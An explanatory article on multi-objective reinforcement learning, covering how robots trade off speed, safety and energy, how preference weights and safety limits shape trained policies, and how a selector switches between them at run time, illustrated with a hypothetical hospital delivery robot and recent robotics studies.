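# Switching at run time between reinforcement learning policies that trade off objectives such as speed and safety

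## Conflicting objectives and the choice left until run time

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on what follows, and over many attempts adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, which is a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. Most machines have to serve several conflicting objectives. A robot that drives faster arrives sooner, but it uses more energy and leaves people less time to step aside. Multi-objective reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for each objective separately, so it can produce several policies that strike different balances. If a machine carries more than one of these policies, someone or something has to choose which one acts at each moment at run time, while the machine is working.

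Engineers more commonly merge the objectives into one number before training. They assign points and penalties to events, train a policy, look at its behaviour, and adjust the points until the result is tolerable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this process semi-blind because engineers try only some of the possible weightings. They also object that it leaves engineers to guess at priorities that other people should set. Their evidence includes two studies of a wet clutch, which a controller must engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the two objectives, and some of its policies performed better than those from the first.

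### Policies, value vectors and dominance

Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each action the machine receives a reward vector $\mathbf{r}$, which holds one number for each of $d \geq 2$ objectives. The value vector of the policy, $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$, lists the expected long-run total for each objective. Its entry for objective $i$ is

$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_i(1) + \gamma\, r_i(2) + \gamma^2\, r_i(3) + \cdots \big]$$

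Here $r_i(t)$ is the reward on objective $i$ after the machine's $t$-th action, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the starting state and in what follows when the machine uses $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In a task that ends, such as a single delivery, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the value vector then lists the expected total reward on each objective.

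Take an imaginary delivery robot in a hospital, with four policies on board:

| Policy | Delivery time | Chance of contact with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 minutes | 2.0% |
| Balanced | 14 minutes | 1.0% |
| Careful | 20 minutes | 0.5% |
| Timid | 22 minutes | 0.8% |

Lower numbers are better in both columns, but reinforcement learning maximises its objectives, so the value vectors contain the negatives of the entries. The value vector for Fast is (−10, −2.0).

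One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'} \ \text{ and }\ \exists j:\ V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'}$$

Careful dominates Timid, since it takes 20 minutes against 22 and has a 0.5% chance of contact against 0.8%. No other pair in the table stands in this relation. Going from Fast to Balanced costs four minutes and removes one percentage point of risk; going from Balanced to Careful costs six minutes and removes half a point. Even Balanced does not dominate Timid, which is eight minutes slower but slightly safer. Fast, Balanced and Careful are therefore the non-dominated policies, and their three value vectors form the Pareto front. (Some authors, Hayes and colleagues among them, use that name for the policies as well.)

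The hospital can drop Timid without asking anyone how much a minute is worth. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) explain in *Divide and Conquer* that every decision-maker whose utility rises with each objective will prefer the dominating option. But whether a policy is dominated depends on which objectives are counted. If Timid were also the quietest policy and noise were an objective, Timid would be back on the Pareto front. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a traffic controller has a single objective for pollution, and the designers have to split it in two after a map of the results shows high levels around a school.

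Whether a policy is non-dominated also depends on which policies it is compared with. In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained one network to control a four-legged robot under many different priorities and tried 100 settings in simulation. Of the resulting behaviours, 67 were non-dominated, meaning that none of the others was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This holds only within that sample, and a policy that nobody trained might dominate any of the 67.

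### Preference weights and the policies they miss

Dominance leaves three candidates and no way to choose between them. The usual next step is to attach preference weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one, and to pick the policy with the highest weighted sum:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi}, \qquad w_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

For the delivery robot, with time in minutes and risk in percentage points, this amounts to minimising $w_{\text{time}} \times \text{minutes} + w_{\text{safety}} \times \text{points}$. The ratio $w_{\text{safety}} / w_{\text{time}}$ has a plain meaning: it is the number of minutes the hospital would give up to remove one percentage point of risk. Balanced buys its extra point of safety over Fast at four minutes. Careful buys half a point more at six minutes, a price of twelve minutes per point. So the weights sort the policies like this:

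| Minutes worth giving up per point | Safety weight | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|
| under 4 | under 0.80 | Fast |
| 4 to 12 | 0.80 to 0.92 | Balanced |
| over 12 | over 0.92 | Careful |

Timid never appears, whatever the weights.

The weights are awkward to handle. Equal weights select Fast when time is measured in minutes but Careful when it is measured in hours, so they are not neutral. d'Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, point out that similar weights can produce very different trade-offs. In the table, every safety weight from 0 to 0.79 selects Fast, while raising the weight from 0.79 to 0.93 moves the choice all the way to Careful and cuts the risk to a quarter.

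A more serious problem arises if Balanced is slightly worse, taking 15 minutes with a 1.4% chance of contact. It is still non-dominated, because it is safer than Fast and quicker than Careful. To prefer it to Fast, the hospital must be willing to accept five extra minutes for a 0.6-point reduction in risk, which means valuing a percentage point at more than 8.3 minutes. To prefer it to Careful, the hospital must be unwilling to accept five extra minutes for a 0.9-point reduction, which means valuing a point at less than 5.6 minutes. Both conditions cannot hold, so no linear weighting selects this version of Balanced. On a graph of time against risk, the straight line from Fast to Careful passes through 1.25% at 15 minutes, and Balanced has a higher risk than that.

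The robot can reach points on that line by choosing between Fast and Careful at random. If it tosses a coin before each delivery and runs Fast on heads and Careful on tails, it averages 15 minutes and 1.25%, which beats the new Balanced. Allowing randomised policies therefore closes the gap. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that positive linear weights reach every non-dominated policy if policies can be randomised, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. Even with randomised policies, the weights give poor control. At the one ratio where Fast and Careful tie, every mixture of the two also ties, so the weights cannot single out the half-and-half mixture.

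A hospital might not accept a robot that chooses between policies by coin flip. Röpke and colleagues note that people often prefer deterministic policies for reasons of safety, accountability or interpretability. If the robot hit someone, it would be hard to explain to that person that a coin flip had decided which policy it followed. If policies must be deterministic, the missing middle option is a real loss, because a set of policies built entirely from weighted sums would give the hospital a choice of 10 minutes or 20 and nothing in between.

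Qiu and colleagues recommend a different rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation. It multiplies each objective's shortfall from the best achievable value by that objective's weight, then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. (Their formula also includes a small constant that does not matter here.) The new Balanced takes five minutes longer than Fast, and its risk is 0.9 of a point higher than Careful's. With weights of 0.15 on time and 0.85 on safety, its largest weighted shortfall is 0.77, compared with 1.28 for Fast and 1.50 for Careful, so the rule selects Balanced. Varying the weights can make the rule select any non-dominated policy, including deterministic ones, but the training algorithms that Qiu and colleagues supply work only for randomised policies.

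### Why the choice may wait

Hayes and colleagues say that a single policy suffices when the user's utility is known in advance and unlikely to change. Leaving the choice until run time is useful when priorities do change. Mousa and colleagues list terrain, payload, mission urgency, the operator's intent and the state of the hardware as things that can change which objective should dominate. For the hospital delivery robot, speed matters more when it is carrying a blood sample for an emergency operation, and avoiding contact becomes the main concern when the corridor is full of visitors. A low battery may add a third objective. Retraining takes too long to respond to these changes. Hayes and colleagues observe that adapting a single policy during operation causes a period of poor behaviour, which a set of policies trained beforehand avoids.

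A change in circumstances can alter what each policy achieves as well as the priorities, and Hayes and colleagues distinguish between the two effects. An urgent sample changes only the weights, not the figures in the robot's table. A wet floor or a heavy load lengthens the stopping distance, so Fast may no longer have a 2.0% chance of contact. In that case the hospital needs new figures before any weighting makes sense.

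The selector is whatever decides which policy, or which set of weights, is in force. It may be a person, such as a dispatcher with a switch marked "urgent", a written rule, such as "use Careful during visiting hours", or a learned component, such as a second network trained to choose. The context consists of the features of the situation that the selector uses to choose. The switching condition is the test that must be met before control passes to another policy, for instance that a person has been within four metres for half a second. The handover is the moment when control passes. The new policy starts from whatever state the old one left, so Careful may take over a robot already moving at Fast's speed. The totals in the table are for deliveries that one policy carries out from door to door, so they don't apply to a delivery split between two policies.

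A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the objective weights as an input and behaves differently as they change, so the selector can set the weights instead of choosing from a fixed set of policies. Mousa and colleagues trained such a network with weights on following the motion command, keeping the body stable and saving energy. On a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, changing only the weights reduced energy use by up to 30.4%, position error by up to 38.7% and the peak deviation of the body's attitude by up to 59.0%, each compared with a balanced setting. These results are good evidence that priorities can be set after training. However, the researchers held the weights fixed throughout every run, so they did not test changing priorities while the robot was moving.

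Changing a robot's priorities differs from changing its command. Most trained robots accept new commands, such as "go to ward 7" or "walk at one metre per second", but training fixes how they balance objectives while carrying them out. Fast and Careful both go to ward 7. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a humanoid robot separate inputs for the command and the weights. The command sets a velocity, and the weights determine how firmly the robot holds to it, or how readily it yields, when somebody pushes or pulls. In one simulated test, the researchers kept the commanded speed at one metre per second and the outside force at 20 newtons for twelve seconds, but changed the weight every four seconds, and the robot's motion changed with it. The two kinds of change can overlap in practice, because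 an operator who orders a lower speed usually gets some extra safety too. But that operator is guessing that slowing down is the way to be safe, whereas a higher safety weight lets the policy choose the means, which might be to keep its speed and stay further from people.

### Utility of the average and utility of each run

Everything so far has compared averages, and for a person in the corridor an average may be the wrong thing to compare. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of totals from one run, and let $u$ be a utility function, which turns such a vector into a single number. There are two places to put $u$:

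$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

A utility function $u$ can be applied to a policy's average result over many runs, or to the result of each run before averaging. The two values are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum of the objectives. Otherwise, the best policy can depend on which value is used.

Suppose the hospital gives safety a utility of 1 if there are no more than 0.02 contacts per delivery, and 0 if there are more. Fast averages exactly 0.02, so when the hospital applies this rule to the averages, Fast, Balanced and Careful all get a utility of 1, and it may as well choose the quickest. If we assume that each delivery has either no contact or one, applying the rule to each run and then averaging the utilities gives Fast 0.98, Balanced 0.99 and Careful 0.995, so safety again distinguishes the policies. Judging each run separately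 takes account of the fact that a person hit by the robot is harmed in a particular run, and that forty-nine other deliveries without contact don't reduce that harm. This second criterion still averages over runs, so a hospital that wants a firm limit on risk has to impose it separately.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average is what matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, every journey has to be on time. A patient who undergoes a treatment once is in the same position as the commuter who faces fines. The ranking of two policies can reverse completely between the two cases. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues give a small example in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), where the utility is the product of two objectives. One policy averages 50% more than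 the other on both objectives, but in every run it scores zero on one of them, so its utility is always zero.

Utility can also depend on single moments. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits things. Injury rises steeply with the force of impact, and many light knocks do less harm than one hard one. The paper also reports a small simulation in which three workers of unequal skill share three toxic jobs over a 30-day month. Judging each month as a whole produced a rotation that kept every worker's dose near the monthly threshold. Judging the long-run average protected the two most skilled workers and left the third with the excess. Judging each day separately produced little rotation. Mertens and colleagues present the simulation only as an illustration. It used three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each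 criterion, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms.

When each run is judged by itself with a non-linear utility, the selector's best action may depend on what the run has accumulated so far. For example, a robot with a fifteen-minute deadline may do best to choose differently at the same corridor junction depending on whether it has used three minutes or nine. A non-linear utility does not split into a part for what has already happened and a part for what is still to come, so, as Hayes and colleagues explain, it breaks the Bellman equation, the recursion that many training methods rely on.

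## Building the policies to switch between

Engineers can train several networks separately, each with its own fixed preference weights, or train one preference-conditioned network, which takes the weights as input. The two designs differ in how much computing they need, how many behaviours engineers have to test, and how abruptly the machine's behaviour changes when its priorities change.

### Several networks or one

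To build separate policies, engineers choose a weight for each objective, multiply each objective's reward by its weight, and train a network on the sum. They then freeze that network and train a new one with the next set of weights. The hospital's delivery robot would store Fast, Balanced and Careful as three files, and its selector would switch between them. The engineers have to guess beforehand which compromises the hospital will want, because adding one later, such as a policy between Balanced and Careful, requires another training run.

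Training a preference-conditioned policy usually goes like this:

1. At the start of each simulated run, the training program draws a set of weights at random and feeds it to the network along with the robot's sensor readings. The weights stay the same until the run ends.
2. After each action the program records a separate reward for each objective. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the long-run total on each objective.
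3. The program uses the weights to combine the rewards and predictions, works out which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more likely under those weights.
4. Engineers then discard the critic and load the policy onto the robot, where the weights become a setting that a person or a program can change.

Training one conditioned network takes more computing than training one fixed policy but can take less than training several. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) taught a four-legged robot to carry two loose boxes, one on top of the other, on a flat board with no raised edges. They trained their conditioned network on 16,384 simulated robots and eight graphics processors, twice what they used for each fixed-weight policy. Four fixed-weight policies,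 which together used twice as much computing as the conditioned network, came close to part of the front it covered. Mousa and colleagues found a saving for a different reason. A policy trained mainly to save energy needed 1,700 to 1,900 training steps before it could last a full 20-second run, because a reward for low effort gives little guidance on how to walk. Their conditioned network, PROMO, needed 550 to 650 steps.

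Using a single conditioned network saves more as the number of settings grows. In *The Operable Pareto Front*, Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a scheduler for two simulated drones that process data for people on the ground, trading the users' delay against the drones' energy use. Training a separate policy for one new trade-off took 988 seconds on a single processor core, while running the conditioned network through a whole flight at a new setting took 0.41 seconds. These figures exclude the initial training of the conditioned network, which learned by imitating 50,000 recorded flights. Memory is rarely the deciding factor. The scheduler occupies 6.5 megabytes, so a dozen networks of that size would fit in under 80 megabytes.

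Separate policies are easier to test than one conditioned network. With three frozen networks, testers have three behaviours to examine, and an engineer who finds a fault in Careful can retrain it without changing Fast. A conditioned network has a continuous range of settings, and retraining it can change the behaviour at all of them. Mousa and colleagues ran 100 settings on 1,024 simulated robots each, about 569 hours of simulated walking in total, and tried four settings on the real robot.

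There is little evidence so far that sharing one network among many priorities makes it worse at each. Mousa and colleagues compared PROMO with four specialists, one balanced and one for each objective. PROMO fell in 8.4% of runs and the specialists in 12.6%. It also scored higher than the matching specialists on following commands and on efficiency, but the stability specialist kept the body steadier than PROMO did at any of the settings compared. At the balanced setting, PROMO followed commands better than the three other controllers in the test but was the least efficient of the four. A hospital that wants the most careful behaviour possible may still have reason to train a policy for that alone.

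A switch between separate policies replaces the whole network at once, so two successive commands to a joint may differ sharply. With a conditioned policy, the selector can change the weights in small steps, so the network's output also changes in small steps. *PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of humanoid robots, designs its network for this purpose, blending the outputs of five sub-networks in proportions that shift gradually with the weights. Gradual changes in the commands do not guarantee that the robot stays stable, and switching between separate policies has the same problem.

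Because step 1 of the training keeps the weights fixed throughout each run, the policy learns to act under each setting as though that setting will stay in force until the end. A robot set to favor speed therefore has no incentive to avoid states that would be awkward if it were switched to favor caution two seconds later.

### Requirements that stay outside the weights

Walking robots need many rewards and penalties just to learn a usable gait. If each became an objective with its own weight, the operator would face a dozen settings with no obvious meaning. Mousa and colleagues therefore gave PROMO's operator three weights. Tracking rewards the robot for matching the commanded speed and turn. Stability penalises tilting, rolling and bouncing, and efficiency penalises high torque, jerky joints and rapid changes of command. A fourth group of terms covers the gait itself: feet must swing for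 long enough, share the work evenly and keep the legs near a normal posture. The operator cannot reach these terms. At each moment the policy learns from

$$u_t = w_{\text{track}}\, r_t^{\text{track}} + w_{\text{stab}}\, r_t^{\text{stab}} + w_{\text{eff}}\, r_t^{\text{eff}} + r_t^{\text{gait}}$$

where the three weights sum to one and the gait term always counts in full.

The researchers tested this choice by training three alternatives. The table also gives the correlation between the weights requested and the rewards obtained. A correlation of 1 means that raising a weight always raised the matching reward.

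| Treatment of the gait terms | Runs ending in a fall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, outside the weights | 6.0% | 0.741 |
| Removed | 13.1% | 0.638 |
| Merged into the three objectives | 16.5% | 0.699 |
| Offered as a fourth weight | 21.8% | 0.447 |

Removing the gait terms produced the largest hypervolume, a standard score for how much of the range of possible outcomes a set of policies dominates. Selecting by hypervolume alone would have meant choosing this design, even though its robots could not walk properly when told to save energy.

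### How closely behaviour follows the weights

Of PROMO's 100 test settings, 67 produced non-dominated behaviours, but many of these were nearly the same. When Mousa and colleagues dropped behaviours that another matched to within 1%, 37 were left, and with a 3% threshold only 14 were left. The correlation between requested and obtained priorities averaged 0.843, ranging from 0.775 for tracking to 0.927 for efficiency.

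The robot fell in 7.5% of runs on average, mostly near the extreme settings, probably because it had not been trained on them. Mousa and colleagues kept every weight at 0.1 or above during training, because a robot with no weight on tracking has little incentive to walk. The 100 test settings came from the full range, including weights close to zero. The trained region covers 49% of that range, so about half of the test settings would have been outside it. Limiting the operator's panel to weights of at least 0.1 would probably prevent some of the falls.

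On the real Go2, the team compared four settings under three kinds of command, with five trials of each combination. In one kind, the robot replayed the same recorded commands at every setting:

| Setting | Energy (joules per metre) | Position error (metres) | Peak tilt (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 124.6 | 0.534 | 0.196 |
| Efficiency | 102.3 | 0.624 | 0.187 |
| Stability | 132.4 | 0.538 | 0.158 |
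| Tracking | 169.6 | 0.405 | 0.281 |

Each setting did best on the measure it was meant to improve. Compared with the balanced setting, the reductions were 17.9% for energy, 24.2% for position error and 19.4% for tilt. The paper's larger headline reductions come from the other two kinds of test, in which a person steered with a joystick. The joystick commands could differ between settings, so the smaller figures are the fairer measure of the weights' effect.

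The joystick tests also had odd results. In fast driving, the stability setting had a smaller position error than the tracking setting, 0.919 metres against 1.187. In slow driving, the stability setting kept the body level but missed the commanded speed by 2.2 metres per second, compared with 0.3 for the balanced setting. Five trials are too few to tell which of these differences would recur, and Mousa and colleagues claim no statistical significance. They held the weights fixed in training and in every reported test, so the results don't show what happens if the operator changes them during a run.

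For the robot carrying boxes, Namura and colleagues tried 21 weightings between moving well and keeping the boxes in place. Payload weights from 0.4 to 1 gave non-dominated behaviour. Below 0.4, the robot often dropped its load and scored worse on both objectives, including movement, which those weights were supposed to favour. This is partly because a training run continued after a box fell, so a policy with a low payload weight lost little by dropping one, whereas in testing a dropped box ended the run and the robot earned no more reward for moving. Namura and colleagues keep the low weights available because a learned component adjusts the weights as the robot walks, and low weights may be useful briefly.

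Li, Wang and colleagues had a simulated humanoid get up from the floor under different weightings of saving energy and resisting pushes. Shifting all the weight from energy to resistance raised the energy used from 463 to 666 joules and the share of robots still standing after a strong push from 62% to 97%. That share rose by 13 points between no weight on resistance and equal weights, and by 16 over the next quarter of the range. With equal weights, the robots used less energy than under an existing fixed controller (518 joules against 550) and more of them stayed standing (76% against 69%). The team showed the two extremes on a real Unitree G1 humanoid but gave no success rates. In simulation, they also switched the weights from one extreme to the other mid-task. They report that the robot carried on without instability, but they show only one sequence and give no measurements.

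Changing one weight can also alter behaviour that the operator meant to leave alone. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid five weights, for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raised each weight in turn from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured how steeply all five rewards changed. In their first simulator, with the objectives combined at the start of the calculation, the average slope was 0.454 for the intended reward and 0.285 for the others. Raising the smoothness weight changed the other four rewards more steeply, with an average slope of 0.375, than it changed the smoothness reward, which had a slope of 0.165.

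Some of this leakage is unavoidable because the weights sum to one, so raising one lowers others. Combining the objectives later, after a separate critic has evaluated each action on each objective, cut the leakage to 0.108. But it also halved the intended response, and the robot's score for walking at the right speed and heading fell from 0.761 to 0.409. In a second simulator, combining them later again reduced leakage, with almost no loss on the main task. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best everywhere, and leave changing the weights during a run to future work.

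### Where the dial stops working

An operator might set the weights with a dial that runs from "save energy" to "save time", but part of the dial may have no effect. In the hospital's table, every safety weight above 0.92 selects Careful because the robot has no safer policy, so raising the weight beyond that point does not change the robot's behavior.

More training would not remove every such limit. The drones of Liao and colleagues use the least power at 8.4 metres per second. Hovering takes 25% more, and flying at 30 metres per second takes 4.8 times as much. Once the drones fly at 8.4 metres per second and take on as little computing as possible, raising the weight on energy cannot save any more. The shortest achievable delay sets the limit at the other end of the front. Beyond either end, the dial saturates, meaning that different positions give the same result.

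Liao and colleagues address this by measuring what the trained network achieves at many settings, then rescaling the dial so that its full range covers only the useful ones. The lowest position now stands for one end of the achievable front and the highest for the other, and the network does not change. The calibration depends on these measurements, so if a headwind or a heavier load moves the ends of the front, part of the dial may again have no effect.

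A policy can saturate despite a high correlation, because correlation measures only whether results follow the requested order. One variant of the drone scheduler, which aimed at ideal outcomes that no flight could reach, had a correlation of 0.98, but its settings covered a range of only 170 seconds of total delay, compared with 616 for the scheduling rules it had learned from. The final version had a lower correlation, 0.93, but covered 601 seconds. Liao and colleagues consider a scheduler usable only if it has a correlation of at least 0.9 and covers at least 80% of the available range. In the humanoid study by Huang and colleagues, the response levelled off at an energy weight of about 0.4 under every training method in the first simulator, so more than half of the weight's range had very little effect.

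The operator can also give the drone scheduler an energy budget in joules, which is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.7. Before each decision, the program subtracts the energy the drones have already used. When the researchers increased the energy needed to fly by half in mid-flight, the scheduler finished 0.6% over budget on average, compared with 17% for a fixed rule that did not track energy use. Even so, 70% of those flights ended slightly over budget, because the budget serves as a target for the network to land near. An overrun of 0.6% hardly matters if the drones keep a reserve of energy, but a limit on collisions may need to be enforced more strictly.

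### Safety as an objective or as a limit

Researchers disagree about whether safety belongs among the weighted objectives at all. One approach gives it a weight like any other objective. The other sets a limit and optimises the remaining objectives within it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \big(V_1^{\pi}, \ldots, V_m^{\pi}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^{\pi} \leq \tau$$

Here $C^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected safety cost, such as its chance of contact with a person, and $\tau$ is the highest value the hospital will accept.

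Treating safety as an objective has the advantage of showing what each degree of it costs. The hospital can see that Careful takes six minutes longer than Balanced, and can decide whether the extra safety is worth it. A limit hides this. If the hospital sets the limit at 1%, the robot will choose Balanced whenever speed is the only other concern, even on a day when nobody would mind waiting six minutes for a safer delivery. A limit can also be impossible to meet. On a wet floor every policy might exceed 1%, and the rule would then leave the robot with nothing it may do. A weighted objective would still rank the policies by risk. (If stopping is an option, the rule may be giving the right answer.)

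The argument for a safety limit is that weights may be badly chosen. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when safety is one of the objectives, the weights determine whether the resulting policy is safe. Any safety weight under 0.80 makes the hospital's robot choose Fast, which has a 2% chance of contact, and a hurried operator or a faulty selector could set such a weight. A 1% limit rules out Fast whatever the weights are. The robot studies offer some support for a limit. PROMO fell most often when its gait requirements became a fourth weight, and the box-carrying robot dropped its load once the weight on its payload objective was low enough. Neither study tested a formal safety limit, however.

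Many designs use both approaches. Liao and colleagues let the operator trade delay against energy, but their problem statement sets a minimum distance between drones regardless of the operator's preference. Missed deadlines only add a penalty to the delay.

### Why deleting the unsafe policies can fail

Li, Shu and colleagues explain why engineers cannot, in general, impose a limit by finding the Pareto front without it and then deleting the policies that break it. An unsafe policy can dominate a safe one. The safe policy then never appears on the front, so it is still missing after the unsafe one is deleted.

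Suppose the hospital compares three routes on time and energy, and separately requires a chance of contact of no more than 1%:

| Policy | Delivery time | Energy | Chance of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting room, full speed | 10 minutes | 30 watt-hours | 2.0% |
| Service corridor | 12 minutes | 35 watt-hours | 1.0% |
| Waiting room, slow | 16 minutes | 20 watt-hours | 0.8% |

The service corridor is longer, so the full-speed run through the waiting room dominates it on time and energy. The Pareto front computed without a safety limit therefore contains only the two waiting-room policies. If the hospital then deletes the unsafe one, only the slow run is left, and the hospital wrongly concludes that a safe delivery takes 16 minutes, when the service corridor is also safe and takes 12. The slow run uses less energy than the corridor but takes longer, so the true safe Pareto front contains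 both. If the slow run were also unsafe, with a 1.2% chance of contact, deletion would leave no policy at all, even though the corridor is safe.

The problem in this example is that the comparison leaves out contact. If the hospital counts contact as a third objective, the service corridor is safer than the full-speed run, so it is no longer dominated and stays on the front. Deleting everything above 1% then gives the right answer. This holds generally when the limit applies to one of the objectives, because a policy that dominates a safe one must be at least as safe. This is a good argument for treating safety as an objective when building the policies and as a limit when choosing between them. The drawbacks are that there is a larger front to search and that the trained policies may include none close to the limit.

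Li, Shu and colleagues build the limit into training instead. They use a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarisation and measure each objective's shortfall from the best value a safe policy can achieve. In the example, the target for time becomes 12 minutes instead of 10. They prove that varying the weights then reaches every point on the safe Pareto front. Their main algorithms start from a policy known to be safe, such as a cautious rule-based driver. The algorithms use worst-case estimates for unmeasured costs, so that with high probability every policy tried during learning respects the limit. The remaining gap to the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ episodes, so halving the gap takes four times as many episodes. One version explores once, without knowing the weights, and can then compute a safe policy for any weights without further trials.

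These guarantees don't yet cover a walking robot, because the proofs assume a finite list of states and actions, whereas joint angles vary continuously. The proofs also cover only randomised policies, and Li, Shu and colleagues leave deterministic ones to later work. The limit applies to average risk. A robot that crossed the waiting room at full speed on one delivery in six, chosen at random, and slowly on the other five would have an average contact risk of exactly 1%. It would count as safe, even though each full-speed delivery would carry twice the permitted risk.

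## What a sequence of policies achieves

A delivery that changes policy halfway has its own value vector, which the figures for Fast, Balanced and Careful don't supply. If policy $\pi$ acts for the first $T$ steps and leaves the robot in state $s_T$, where $\pi'$ takes over, the value vector of the run is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{r}(1) + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}(2) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}\,\mathbf{r}(T) + \gamma^{T}\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}(s_T)\big]$$

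The last term contains the expected total of $\pi'$ from $s_T$ onwards, but the hospital knows only the expected totals for starting at the pharmacy door, where deliveries begin.

### Switching between deliveries and during them

If a coin toss before each delivery decides between Fast and Careful, deliveries take 15 minutes on average and have a 1.25% chance of contact, because each one follows a single policy throughout.

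Now suppose that Fast drives through the main hall, while Careful uses a back corridor that starts at the pharmacy. The selector changes from Fast to Careful when the robot is halfway down the hall, after 5 minutes and a 1% risk of contact. Driving back to the pharmacy takes another 5 minutes and adds another 1% risk, and Careful then adds 20 minutes and 0.5%. The delivery takes 30 minutes with about a 2.5% chance of contact, which is slower and riskier than using either policy alone.

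Switching during a delivery can also beat the coin toss. Suppose that both policies use the same corridor, which is empty in its first half and crowded in its second:

| Policy | Empty half | Crowded half | Whole delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 min, 0.20% | 5 min, 1.80% | 10 min, 2.00% |
| Careful | 10 min, 0.05% | 10 min, 0.45% | 20 min, 0.50% |
| Fast, then Careful | 5 min, 0.20% | 10 min, 0.45% | 15 min, 0.65% |
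| Careful, then Fast | 10 min, 0.05% | 5 min, 1.80% | 15 min, 1.85% |

Both switched deliveries take as long as the coin toss does on average. Going fast where the corridor is empty roughly halves the coin toss's risk, and going fast where it is crowded raises the risk by half. (The table assumes that Careful can take over smoothly from a robot at full speed.)

A series of sensible choices can still produce a bad run. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, illustrate this with an eight-by-eight grid that has three non-dominated routes. A path that follows one or another of these routes at every step can still be dominated as a whole. Their method avoids this by picking a target total at the start and subtracting each reward as it arrives. If the target is (2.2, 0.4) and the first action earns (0.2, 0), the next action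 must be one that can still earn (2.0, 0.4). This is simple when the outcome of each action is certain, but harder when it is random.

Van Moffaert and Nowé's algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, stores a set of value vectors for each action, and the policies it learns may depend on the time as well as the state. That can help even when the state never changes. For example, a cleaning robot might be able to mop, earning (1, 0) per step, empty bins, earning (0, 1), or do both badly, earning (0.4, 0.4). A deterministic policy that depends only on the state has to repeat one action forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, always doing both badly is worth 4.0 on each objective, while alternating between mopping and emptying bins is worth 5.3 on the first and 4.7 on the second. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, likewise report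 that time-varying and randomised policies share rewards among objectives more fairly than fixed deterministic ones. The drawback is that the number of time-varying policies can grow exponentially in tasks that never end, and Van Moffaert and Nowé restrict their algorithm to tasks that do end.

### Steering a running average

A hospital may be content if deliveries average no more than 15 minutes and no more than a 1.25% chance of contact. In steering, a controller alternates between policies to bring the running average into such a target. Mannor and Shimkin, in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, use a reference state to which the machine keeps returning, such as the robot's charging dock. The method works as follows:

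1. At the dock, the controller computes the average reward vector so far, $\mathbf{x}$. If $\mathbf{x}$ is inside the target, any policy will do.
2. If $\mathbf{x}$ is outside, the controller finds the nearest point of the target, $\mathbf{c}$, and uses the direction from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{c}$ as its weights.
3. The robot runs the policy that is best under those weights until it next returns to the dock.

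Let $\boldsymbol{\ell}(\pi)$ be the average reward vector that policy $\pi$ earns between visits to the dock. The running average converges to the target if, for every $\mathbf{x}$ outside it, some policy satisfies

$$\big(\boldsymbol{\ell}(\pi) - \mathbf{c}\big)\cdot(\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{x}) \geq 0$$

The policy's own average must lie on or beyond the plane that touches the target at $\mathbf{c}$, so that running the policy moves the overall average toward that plane. A finite set of policies is enough if the hospital accepts a slightly larger target.

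After one delivery on Fast, the expected time is 10 minutes and the expected risk is 2.0%. Only the risk is too high, so the controller selects Careful for the next delivery, which brings the expected average over the two to 15 minutes and 1.25%. A coin toss between the policies would give the same average, but here the choice isn't random. The robot also changes policy only at the dock, so it never has to turn back in the hall.

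Steering is most useful when other people or machines affect the outcome unpredictably, because Mannor and Shimkin's guarantee holds whatever those others do. Mannor and Shimkin note that without such interference, a single fixed policy, possibly randomised, can reach any target that steering can. Steering then has an advantage only if the hospital rules out randomised policies.

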